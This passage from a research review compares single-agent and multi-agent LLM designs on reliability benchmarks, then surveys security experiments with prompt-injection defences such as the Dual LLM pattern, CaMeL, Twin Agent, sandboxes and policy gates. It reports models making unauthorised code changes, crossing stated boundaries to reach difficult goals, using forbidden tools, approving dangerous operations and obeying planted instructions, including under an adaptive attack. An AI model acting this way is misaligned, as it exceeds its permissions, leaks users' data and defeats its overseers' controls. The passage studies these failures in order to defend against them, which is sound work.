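They first measured the harm from long contexts and from handoffs. In 17,000 steps taken by single agents, the failure rate rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they had agents process twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same context and once from a note. After they adjusted for context length, the estimated loss was 0.036, but this was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18.

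From these measurements, they calculated that five-step agents should overtake a single agent at 10 transactions. They compared both designs on 100 ledgers at each of three greater lengths:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

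A ledger counted as a success if the agents processed every non-fee transaction correctly and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. Anchan and Sen left out fees because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one mistake makes later fees wrong too. The divided system also got the exact final balance more often, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

Every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result, and dividing the work gave better results at all three lengths. But the crossing remains untested, because the shortest ledgers had twice the predicted number of transactions. The estimate of 10 was also imprecise, with a range of 6 to 27. The predictions used only data from single-agent and handoff runs, but Anchan and Sen settled on their method of analysis after all the runs had finished.

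The two systems did not use quite the same amount of compute either. Each step had the same token limit, but the divided system also generated handoff notes outside that limit. At 20 transactions, it generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent. The single agent might have done better if it had used that many tokens and checked its work with the extra ones. At 100 transactions, the two generated about the same number of tokens, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its whole history at every step. The divided system still failed on 89 of 100 ledgers at that length.

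A smaller experiment with the same model suggests that long contexts don't always cause such a steep decline. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of those replies still contained the right number. Repeating the format instruction beside the question might fix most of these omissions without dividing the work among agents. A later comparison of 260 configurations, covered in the next section, found that the benefit of adding agents varies greatly by task.

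### What a handoff loses

The ledger task made handoffs fairly easy because reversals and releases reached back at most twelve transactions, and each agent had instructions to list the last twelve in its handoff note. An orchestrator that condenses applicant records doesn't have a list of what the recruiter will want next.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a tree of agents in which each agent condenses the findings it receives and passes them up. An agent that receives b findings keeps each with probability C/b^δ, so it loses a larger share when it has more to read. A single agent that reads all N findings keeps C × N^(1−δ) of them on average, while a tree with k levels keeps Cᵏ × N^(1−δ). Each agent in the tree reads less, but losses compound across levels and exactly cancel the benefit of the shorter contexts. Since C is at most 1, adding levels can't increase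 the number of findings that reach the final answer.

Data from 600 research runs gave a C of 0.57. Separate records of multi-agent runs suggested that about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another leads to work that misses the point. Together, these figures imply that a two-level system keeps only 54% of what a single agent would. That figure is probably too low, because C was estimated from how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, and an agent may ignore useless results.

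He's model still gives a reason to divide the work. A specialist's mistake disappears when the specialist finishes, unless it gets into the report, while a mistake in the orchestrator's context stays for the rest of the job. With 100 findings, a two-level tree puts only ten summaries in the orchestrator's context. At the measured values, two or three levels give the best trade-off in the model between keeping mistakes out of that context and losing findings.

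The amount of communication also depends on the task. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves results for three kinds of problem in which each agent holds part of the input. Looking up one applicant's phone number needs one short reply, however many agents share the database. Agents keeping a running total can work in parallel and finish sooner, but more agents must send more messages. A question such as "who is the manager of this applicant's referee?" may need facts held by different agents, so each step can require another exchange, with no saving in time.

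The paper's experiments with Llama 3.3 70B mostly agreed with the theory. When the task was to find one fact in a long document, agents that each read one section stayed accurate as the document grew, while copies that each read the whole document and then voted became less accurate. The divided system was usually better on chained questions too, but the voting copies sometimes did better when the chain had only four links, probably because the divided system's extra exchanges gave it more chances to fail.

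### Fresh contexts without separate agents

The benefit in Anchan and Sen's model comes from clearing the context, and a single agent can do that too. If it clears its context every five transactions and continues from its own notes, it has the same short contexts and handoff losses as four separate agents. It could also keep every tool and permission. The model therefore supports breaking up long jobs, but it gives no reliability reason to narrow permissions.

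*LEAD* (2026) found that on long puzzles, giving the model each step as a separate task improved reliability much more than cutting old text from its context, which was not enough by itself. A general agent could still work through such tasks one at a time.

For the recruiter's request to summarise the applicants for Julie, the model gives little reason to expect three agents to make fewer mistakes than one. The job has only a few steps, so a single agent's context is unlikely to fill up unless the records are very long. Splitting the job among three agents would require a handoff at almost every step.

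## Benchmark comparisons of one agent and several

The theory in the last section predicts that dividing work among several agents will help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests this prediction. Its 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

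The study ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, three agents attempt the task separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks what they return. In the decentralised design, three agents debate as equals. The hybrid design is the centralised one with some direct messages between agents. All five designs had the same tools and task prompts.

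The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Orchestrator and three agents | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's research | 35% | 63% | 63% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 32% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Workbench | Email, calendars and other office work | 63% | 62% | 66% (decentralised) |
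| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

The study's best-known results are relative changes. The orchestrator raised success on financial analysis by 80.8%, from 34.9% to 63.1%. Independent agents lowered success on PlanCraft by 70.0%, from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average across all six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the centralised design on 46.3%.

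The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. A question about a merger is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. With several agents, the orchestrator gave the recipe lookup to one, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The recruiter's request to summarize for Julie is more like the crafting task, since each step needs the result of the one before.

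Kim and colleagues say the compute was matched at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But their settings allowed a single agent ten iterations per task, and the centralised design up to 45 (three agents, five rounds, three iterations each). The centralised design took 27.7 turns on average, and the single agent took 7.2. This difference makes the losses on PlanCraft more convincing and the gains on financial analysis less convincing, because a single agent might also have found more with 45 iterations.

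### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues use a regression on all 260 configurations to derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They reason that coordination still adds overhead when few failures are left to fix.

The results for individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit the rule well. The single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 18 pairings of model and benchmark, and the best multi-agent design beat it in all nine. In the other nine pairings, the best multi-agent design beat it only once. Each score comes from just 20 tasks, though, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Taking the best of four noisy scores also favours the multi-agent side, so the nine wins are weaker evidence for the rule than they appear, while the eight cases without a win are stronger evidence. Workbench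 is an exception, since debate helped slightly there even though single agents averaged 63%.

The statistical support for an exact threshold is weaker. The 45% figure is one coefficient divided by another, and the first, for the number of agents, is indistinguishable from zero. The p-value of the term for diminishing returns rises from 0.004 in the basic analysis to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for similarity among results on the same benchmark. The paper says its finding survives this correction, but the term that remains significant shows only that tasks which suit a single agent tend to suit several agents too.

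The same correction weakens a second finding, that coordination does more harm on tasks with many tools, raising its p-value from 0.002 to 0.205. The proposed explanation is that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to handle complicated tools. But the number of tools varied only between benchmarks, so the study can't separate its effect from other differences between, say, office work and Minecraft. Debate also helped slightly on Workbench, which had the most tools (16). Taken alone, the coefficient even implies the opposite, that a single agent's greater efficiency matters less when there are many tools.

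The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success among held-out configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full version picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three and was wrong each time.

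### What the error amplification figures measure

People often quote this study as finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, relative to a single agent set at 1. Kim and colleagues based them on the tokens in each trace.

The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. The paper separately reports the multi-agent failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Ratios calculated from the average success rates are similar or lower. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, a ratio of 1.18, and the centralised design failed on 53.7%, a ratio of 1.01.

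| Design | Error amplification in traces | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 may still reflect a real difference, since the orchestrator checks the agents' work and the independent design has no check. But in the regression, the trace measure had no significant effect of its own on success. The last column is the better guide for deciding how to build the recruiting assistant. It shows that agents with an orchestrator avoid the extra failures of independent agents and fail about as often as a single agent.

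### Automated designs against repeated sampling

Multi-agent systems often beat a single agent partly because they generate more text. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the single agent use extra compute too, by answering each question five times and taking the most common answer. They compared this repeated sampling with six frameworks that automatically choose which agents to create and how to combine their answers.

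With GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, repeated sampling got 83.9% right for about $67. The best framework got 81.6% for $126, and the worst got 67.6% for $650. On a set of software bugs, repeated sampling scored 57.1% and the frameworks scored between 27.2% and 56.0%.

The paper's summary says that the frameworks "consistently underperform", which is a little too strong. On very hard maths questions, one framework raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2% at eleven times the cost, and another raised it to 37.6% at about 1.25 times the cost. On science questions, a framework raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 83.1% to 87.3% at a lower cost, though in a single run.

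The agents in these systems often barely divided the work. In one framework, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Agents given expert roles, such as "Molecular Chemist", reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 54.4% when every agent was called an assistant. A second framework was meant to search for sophisticated workflows, but half of its 14 final designs consisted only of running the same question three times and combining the answers. These results are discouraging for agents that are narrow only by instruction, since a job title gives a model no new information and removes nothing distracting from its context.

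Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote a task suited to division among several agents. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The question might be which investor could have reached a target profit first. They also designed a system for the task by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list. For each investor, a second agent then finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculation.

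| Model | Repeated sampling | Expert-designed division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |

The GPT-5 result is the strongest in these comparisons in favour of dividing work among several agents. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the division because it kept making mistakes in the retrieval and calculation steps themselves.

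But the change involved more than using separate agents. People who knew how to solve the problem had written down the steps, and an ordinary Python program started the agents, passed data between them and compared the investors at the end. Anthropic calls this kind of system, whose path is fixed in code, a workflow. A fairer test of dividing the work would give a single GPT-5 agent the same steps and the same comparison program. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the 39.5-point gain came from using several agents.

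### Stronger models usually gain less

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran published multi-agent systems with a newer model. The older scores come from the systems' original papers, which used an early ChatGPT model.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT, one agent → several | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent → several |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% |
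| MBPP (short programs) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% |

Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because a model that scores 90% has only ten points left to gain. But the share of failures that the extra agents fixed also fell, from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 33% to 6% on MBPP. On most questions, the single agent and the group either both succeeded or both failed, and switching to a stronger model mainly increased the number on which both succeeded.

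The exception was AIME, a difficult maths competition, where several agents consistently did better than one. They also used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens, so sampling the single agent repeatedly might have closed the gap.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working through the same subtasks. In one, a single agent did them all in a shared context. In the other, separate agents passed short messages from one subtask to the next. Only the handoff differed, so the comparison isolates its effect. In 18 comparisons across five benchmarks and three models, separate agents did better where the messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. Where the messages lost useful information, the advantage shrank or reversed, especially with stronger models.

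They write the gain from a handoff as

G = H(M | m) − βΔ(m)

where M is the full context and m is the message. H(M | m) is the amount of information in the context that the message leaves out, and Δ(m) is how much information useful for the next subtask is lost. The weight β rises with the model's ability, on the assumption that a stronger model copes better with clutter and so has more use for a full context. In the ledger model of the previous section, this corresponds to a smaller penalty for each extra token. The formula describes the trade-off but doesn't predict accuracy, because it counts any reduction in context as a benefit, including text that did no harm.

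Newer models can still gain from working in a multi-agent system on tasks they do poorly alone. In later runs by Kim and colleagues on BrowseComp-Plus, the best multi-agent design raised GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%, but Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The three models have the same score on a general index of ability, so how well a model does the task alone seems to be a better guide to the gain than how advanced it is.

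None of the comparisons in this section includes a model released in the second half of 2026. If the pattern holds, those models should gain less on these benchmarks from splitting work among several agents, but people will probably give them longer and harder jobs.

### A favourable result with a generous judge

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) reports much larger benefits. Its system answers questions such as "Which area in Washington has the most electric cars?" from public datasets. An orchestrator directs one specialist that clarifies the question and others that find a dataset, analyse it and write a report. The researchers removed one specialist at a time, left its work to the orchestrator, and had a language model judge whether the full or the reduced system wrote the better report. With the strongest of five models, the full system won 97.5% of comparisons on average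 over 50 questions.

These comparisons show that a system built around four specialists gets worse when one is missing, which is also true of a badly designed system. They don't include a general agent that does the whole job. Only the analysis specialist had an environment for running code, so removing that specialist also removed the system's ability to run code, unless the orchestrator inherited the environment.

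The scoring favoured the full system too. For completeness, the judge chose the report that better covered "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions". These are almost exactly the stages the four specialists handle, so a report from a system without one of them was likely to lose points whether or not its answer was right. For factual consistency, the judge looked for contradictions and for agreement between the data and the analysis, but didn't compare the answer with a known correct one. Against a GPT-4o mini version without the analysis specialist, the full system won 88% of comparisons on completeness but only 42% on factual consistency.

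### Voting among three models

Several agents can also do the same job and vote. In the Towers of Hanoi run, voting greatly reduced errors, on the assumption that the copies erred independently. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when errors may not be independent and the program that counts the votes can also fail.

If Φ is the probability that at least two of three agents fail, and θ_V is the probability that the voter fails, the whole system fails with probability

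θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

The system's failure rate cannot be lower than the voter's failure rate, θ_V. If the voter mishandles 5% of cases, the system fails on at least 5%, no matter how many agents it has or how good they are.

Shared failures set another limit. Suppose that each of three agents fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, at least two fail together in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases, so voting removes most failures. Now suppose that half of each agent's failures have a common cause, such as an ambiguous prompt, which defeats all three at once. The common cause alone accounts for 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each agent fails independently with probability (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 = 5.3%, and at least two do so in 0.8% of them. The total is

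0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

or about twice the rate for independent failures. If every failure is shared, the rate is 10%, and the vote is no better than one agent. Three copies of one model with the same prompt and the same documents are likely to share more of their failures than three different models would.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a system that reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists a substance's official hazard statements. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, each read the pages for nine substances ten times. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of statements. After the exclusion of three calls that failed because of server errors, the results were:

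| Reader | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

All the failures occurred with substances that have more than one hazard statement, and the estimates assume that 80% of substances do. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions and leave out sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger.

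Voting was clearly better than the weakest model, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. For a team that wants reliability, the useful comparison is therefore between a vote and its best single model, which it would otherwise use. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated the vote's failure rate from the three models' separate results. A voting component that failed 5% of the time raised the calculated rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini alone.

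The voting rule caused the vote's one failure. A server error made a Gemini call fail, leaving two readers, and the rule then required both to agree. Qwen omitted a hazard statement that GPT-5-mini had found, so the vote dropped it.

Nine substances are too few for firm conclusions. The 267 usable runs were mostly repeats of the same pages, and all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. When the researchers counted each substance once, the ranges for the vote and for the best model overlapped almost completely. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would both have been wrong in about three runs, but this never happened. That is weak evidence about whether models share failures, because Gemini failed on only one of the seven harder substances and Qwen on three, which left a 4 in 7 chance that they would have no failed substance in common.

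Their calculation also covers only shared failures in which all three models are wrong. Two weaker models could make the same mistake and outvote the best model when it is right.

### Permissions and rare failures

These studies rarely vary what the agents are allowed to do. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, and the frameworks that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested differ mainly in their prompts and in how they combine answers. The results therefore concern divided instructions and contexts, and provide very little evidence about narrow permissions, which could raise or lower accuracy. An agent with only two tools has fewer chances to pick the wrong one, but it may also lack one it needs. To measure the effect for the recruiting assistant, researchers could run the same three agents twice, once with every tool available to all of them and once with each agent limited to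 its own tools.

Average accuracy also weights all failures equally. Leaving one applicant out of a summary counts as one failed task, and so does emailing the whole list to a stranger. If the assistant leaks the list but also gives Julie a correct summary, a benchmark that checks only the summary will record the task as a success.

Even a benchmark that tested for leaks would need to be much larger than these to find rare ones. If a type of failure never occurs in n independent tasks, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. That limit is 3% for the 100 tasks per configuration in Workbench and about 14% for the 20 in Terminal-Bench. Ruling out a leak rate above one in 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 tasks without a leak, and a company that handles 10,000 requests a month would still have about ten leaks a month at that leak rate.

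## Attack experiments on separated permissions

The benchmarks in the last section mostly gave every design the same tools and had no attacker. Security researchers limit what agents may do, then try to make them exceed those limits. Their experiments cover limits on instructions, permissions and abilities, which differ greatly in how well they withstand attack.

### Narrow instructions

A clear instruction works well when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 requests each, with no attacker involved. With the original requests, between 13 and 54 of each agent's runs ended with changes that the user had not authorised. When the researchers added a statement of what was in scope, no agent even proposed such a change, although zero in 128 runs is still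 consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The statement also raised the share of runs that reached the correct final state, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

A difficult goal alone can lead a model to break an instruction. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives eight models security-testing tasks with a stated boundary. When the only route to the goal lay outside the boundary, the models crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Models with almost the same ability crossed it at very different rates. Explicitly forbidding a tool doesn't reliably prevent its use either. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), small models chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of adversarial cases, in which that tool was the best fit for the task.

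Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether a model stays within its assigned job. They turned each model into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and an HR helper, using only a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. They then asked harmless exam questions unrelated to the job, first openly and then disguised as relevant requests.

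| Model | Answers relevant questions | Refuses open off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |

The two best models performed almost as well when the questions were disguised, so weak adherence is not inevitable. But this test used a fixed set of questions, and the researchers also found individual requests that drew GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 off topic. Adding a reminder after each question to focus on the system prompt helped some models with little downside. It raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while the share of relevant questions it answered fell by about one percentage point. But the same reminder cut the share of relevant questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite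 answered from 97% to 57%.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested whether models would permit damaging operations, such as deleting protected files. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were each instructed to require explicit approval before anything dangerous. Each model then decided 150 cases five times. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

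That figure overstates how often the models ignored the instruction, because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the grounds that an unattended agent has nobody to ask and may approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused, although it asked for approval in about a third of its calls. The 78.1% is therefore a fair warning about agents that run alone, but too pessimistic for agents with a person watching. The models were also inconsistent, however approval requests are counted. With their randomness setting at zero, all five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

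### Separating the reader from the planner

The simplest way to limit permissions is to remove tools that an agent doesn't need. This helps little when the agent's job requires both reading outside text and taking actions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting such an agent in two, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans and requests actions but never reads untrusted content, which is left to a second model that has no tools.

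With the recruiter's request for a summary, the pattern works like this:

1. The planning model reads the request and asks for the applicants' records.
2. An ordinary program fetches the records and stores them under a label, such as RECORDS. The planning model sees only the label.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of RECORDS. The reading model writes one, and the program stores it as SUMMARY.
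4. The planning model requests a chat message to Julie that contains SUMMARY. The program inserts the text as it sends the message.

The reading model may well follow the dishonest applicant's planted sentence, but it can only write a different summary. The planning model never receives the sentence, so the sentence can't cause it to send an email.

The Dual LLM pattern separates models by whether they read untrusted text, and no model that chooses actions reads it. The three-agent assistant is divided differently, and a planted sentence can reach its messaging agent through the orchestrator.

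CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on the pattern. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before any model reads untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies rules about where it may go. For example, if the plan takes an email address from an applicant's record, the interpreter can stop the program from sending confidential text to that address.

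In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 41.5% with no defence to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%. They allowed CaMeL three attempts at each plan instead of the usual ten, and they put the original paper's completion rate at about 35%.

A second run, in *SecureClaw* (2026), gave almost the same result. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29.9% without attacks, so the attacks don't explain its low completion rate. SecureClaw's own defence lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last. With it, the agent completed 61% of tasks when there were no attacks, and few attacks succeeded.

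A stronger model would probably lose less performance, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct plan without seeing the data. But some jobs can't be planned that way. If the recruiter asks the assistant to deal with whatever the applicants have sent, the right steps depend on the contents of their messages.

Other ways of separating permissions lose less utility. Prompt Flow Integrity, by Kim and colleagues, gives the privileged agent an identifier in place of untrusted text. Across several models on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed its task and resisted attack 27.8% of the time. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the rate was 55.7% and no attacks succeeded. However, the design's requests for approval take up the user's time.

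### Twin Agent

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent to pass the acting agent some information from untrusted text, but not all of it. An exploring agent reads all the untrusted text but can't take any privileged action. A second agent, called the safe agent, can act but never reads that text directly. Before each step, the exploring agent may send the safe agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark.

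The exploring agent also sees what the safe agent has done so far, so it doesn't need to summarise everything it has read. If the task is to fix a bug, it might just name the function to look at next. A hint this short should leave little room for a persuasive attack. Recent models can still fall for planted instructions, but in the researchers' experience those instructions usually have to be long. A separate detector also checks each hint and blocks any that look like an attack.

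| Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with planted instructions, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 95.0% | 10.0% |
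| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | No defence | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The two agents that exchanged no messages completed nothing on SWE-bench because the bug report was untrusted, so the agent that could change the code had no information about the bug. One short hint per step restored the success rate to that of the undefended agent. Twin Agent's slightly higher scores are probably noise, since 1.3 percentage points on 232 bugs is three bugs. DecodingTrust-Agent, which tests work with customer records and finance, had only 60 tasks, so GPT-5.2's improvement there is a fall from six successful attacks to two.

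The AgentDojo average also obscures a drop in completion on the Slack tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%, while completion rose on travel, banking and office work. Twin Agent costs more to run, about twice as much per bug with hints of up to 100 characters.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. Hu and colleagues then designed one specifically for Twin Agent, assuming the attacker knew how it worked. This attack fully compromised the exploring agent, which forwarded whatever hint the attacker wanted. The safe agent still carried out the malicious action in only 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. None of the 11 failures recurred when the researchers ran each task five more times. They look like occasional lapses, so an attacker who can keep trying will eventually trigger one.

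This 4.7% comes from letting any outside text reach the agent that acts. CaMeL's planner reads no outside text, so CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how easily a model can be fooled. Twin Agent's protection does, and Hu and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee. They also varied the length of the hints from 50 to 200 characters, and longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but let more attacks through. Losing information at a handoff, which the last two sections treated as a drawback, is part of the protection when some of that information comes from an attacker.

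### Dividing roles or enforcing rules

CaMeL and Twin Agent both divide the work between models and use ordinary code to keep the models apart, so their results can't show how much of the protection comes from the division and how much from the code. Jing's second experiment helps separate these two effects, although its title suggests that it tests division.

The system has four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate checks it against a written policy, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. An approval works once and covers only the exact file that the gate checked. The agent under control can't alter the gate, the policy or the log. Jing added the protections in stages and measured how many of 117 attacks got through:

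| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A simple gate | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox is an operating system feature that restricts which files a program can change, whatever the program's instructions. It accounts for all of the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) because the sandbox allowed less than the policy did, while the gate alone refused none.

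The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with usable results succeeded (7.6%). The close match is partly luck, since the five that succeeded were not the five the model had predicted. A more direct test compared the same attacks with the sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 usable pairs, the attack failed with the sandbox on and succeeded with it off, and in none did the reverse happen. All these results come from one researcher's system on one Windows computer.

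The experiment is mainly evidence for enforcement outside the model, rather than for dividing the work among four roles. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, and the sandbox would restrict a general agent just as well. Every test began with an action already drafted, so the experiment did not test whether a separate planner drafts better actions.

In Jing's instruction experiment, the three language models decided which actions to allow, so the results show what might happen if a model served as the gate. They let through between 90% and 100% of the attempts to get around the rules, again counting requests for approval as permission. The sample was smaller, so the comparison with 7.7% is rough, but the gap is very wide. Having a second party approve each action is much less useful if an attacker can persuade that party to approve it.

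*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares enforcement with IsolateGPT, an earlier system whose design is close to what advocates of narrow agents recommend. IsolateGPT gives every tool its own isolated agent and has a central planner assign the work. On jobs that needed several tools, it reduced task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases. Ji and colleagues also showed that poisoned reference documents could still mislead it, because its planner is a language model too.

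Their own system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database, follows the flow of information between them, and blocks any path that a written policy forbids. It doesn't divide the work any further. None of the benchmark attacks succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. The developers were testing their own defence, so they had an interest in a good result, and a policy can only block the paths that somebody thought to forbid. But like Jing's comparison, this one found that code outside the model provided strong protection without one agent per tool, and that using one agent per tool had significant drawbacks.

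Dividing the work can still stop some attacks that enforcement misses. Most of the attacks that got past Muruaga's gateway used a type of action that the user's own task required, such as adding a calendar event. CaMeL sets the sequence of actions before any model reads the planted text, so the text can't add an event, though it might still change what an event says. This protection comes from separating the model that reads the text from the model that chooses the actions, not from giving the database and the messages to different agents. CaMeL is harder to apply when several agents already share the job, a case that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested separately.

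### Narrow abilities

A model that could do only one job would not need a separate check to block other requests. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate this by making general models refuse everything outside a chosen job. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse. Circuit breakers change how the model processes unwanted requests internally, so that its output becomes incoherent, often one word repeated many times. A probe is a small classifier trained to decide from the model's internal state whether a request is allowed, without changing the model itself.

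In one experiment, they limited Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to maths and programming:

| Method | Wrongly refused | Refused, kinds of task seen in training | Refused, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse the kinds of request it was trained on, but this only partly carried over to other kinds. In a second experiment, with a different set of permitted tasks, the fine-tuned model refused just 28% of new kinds of request, while the same model given only an instruction refused 42%. More varied training examples and larger models helped, but the researchers found none of the methods "even close to perfect" against adversarial prompts. Circuit breakers generally resisted these prompts better than fine-tuning,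 but their settings were hard to get right. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024.

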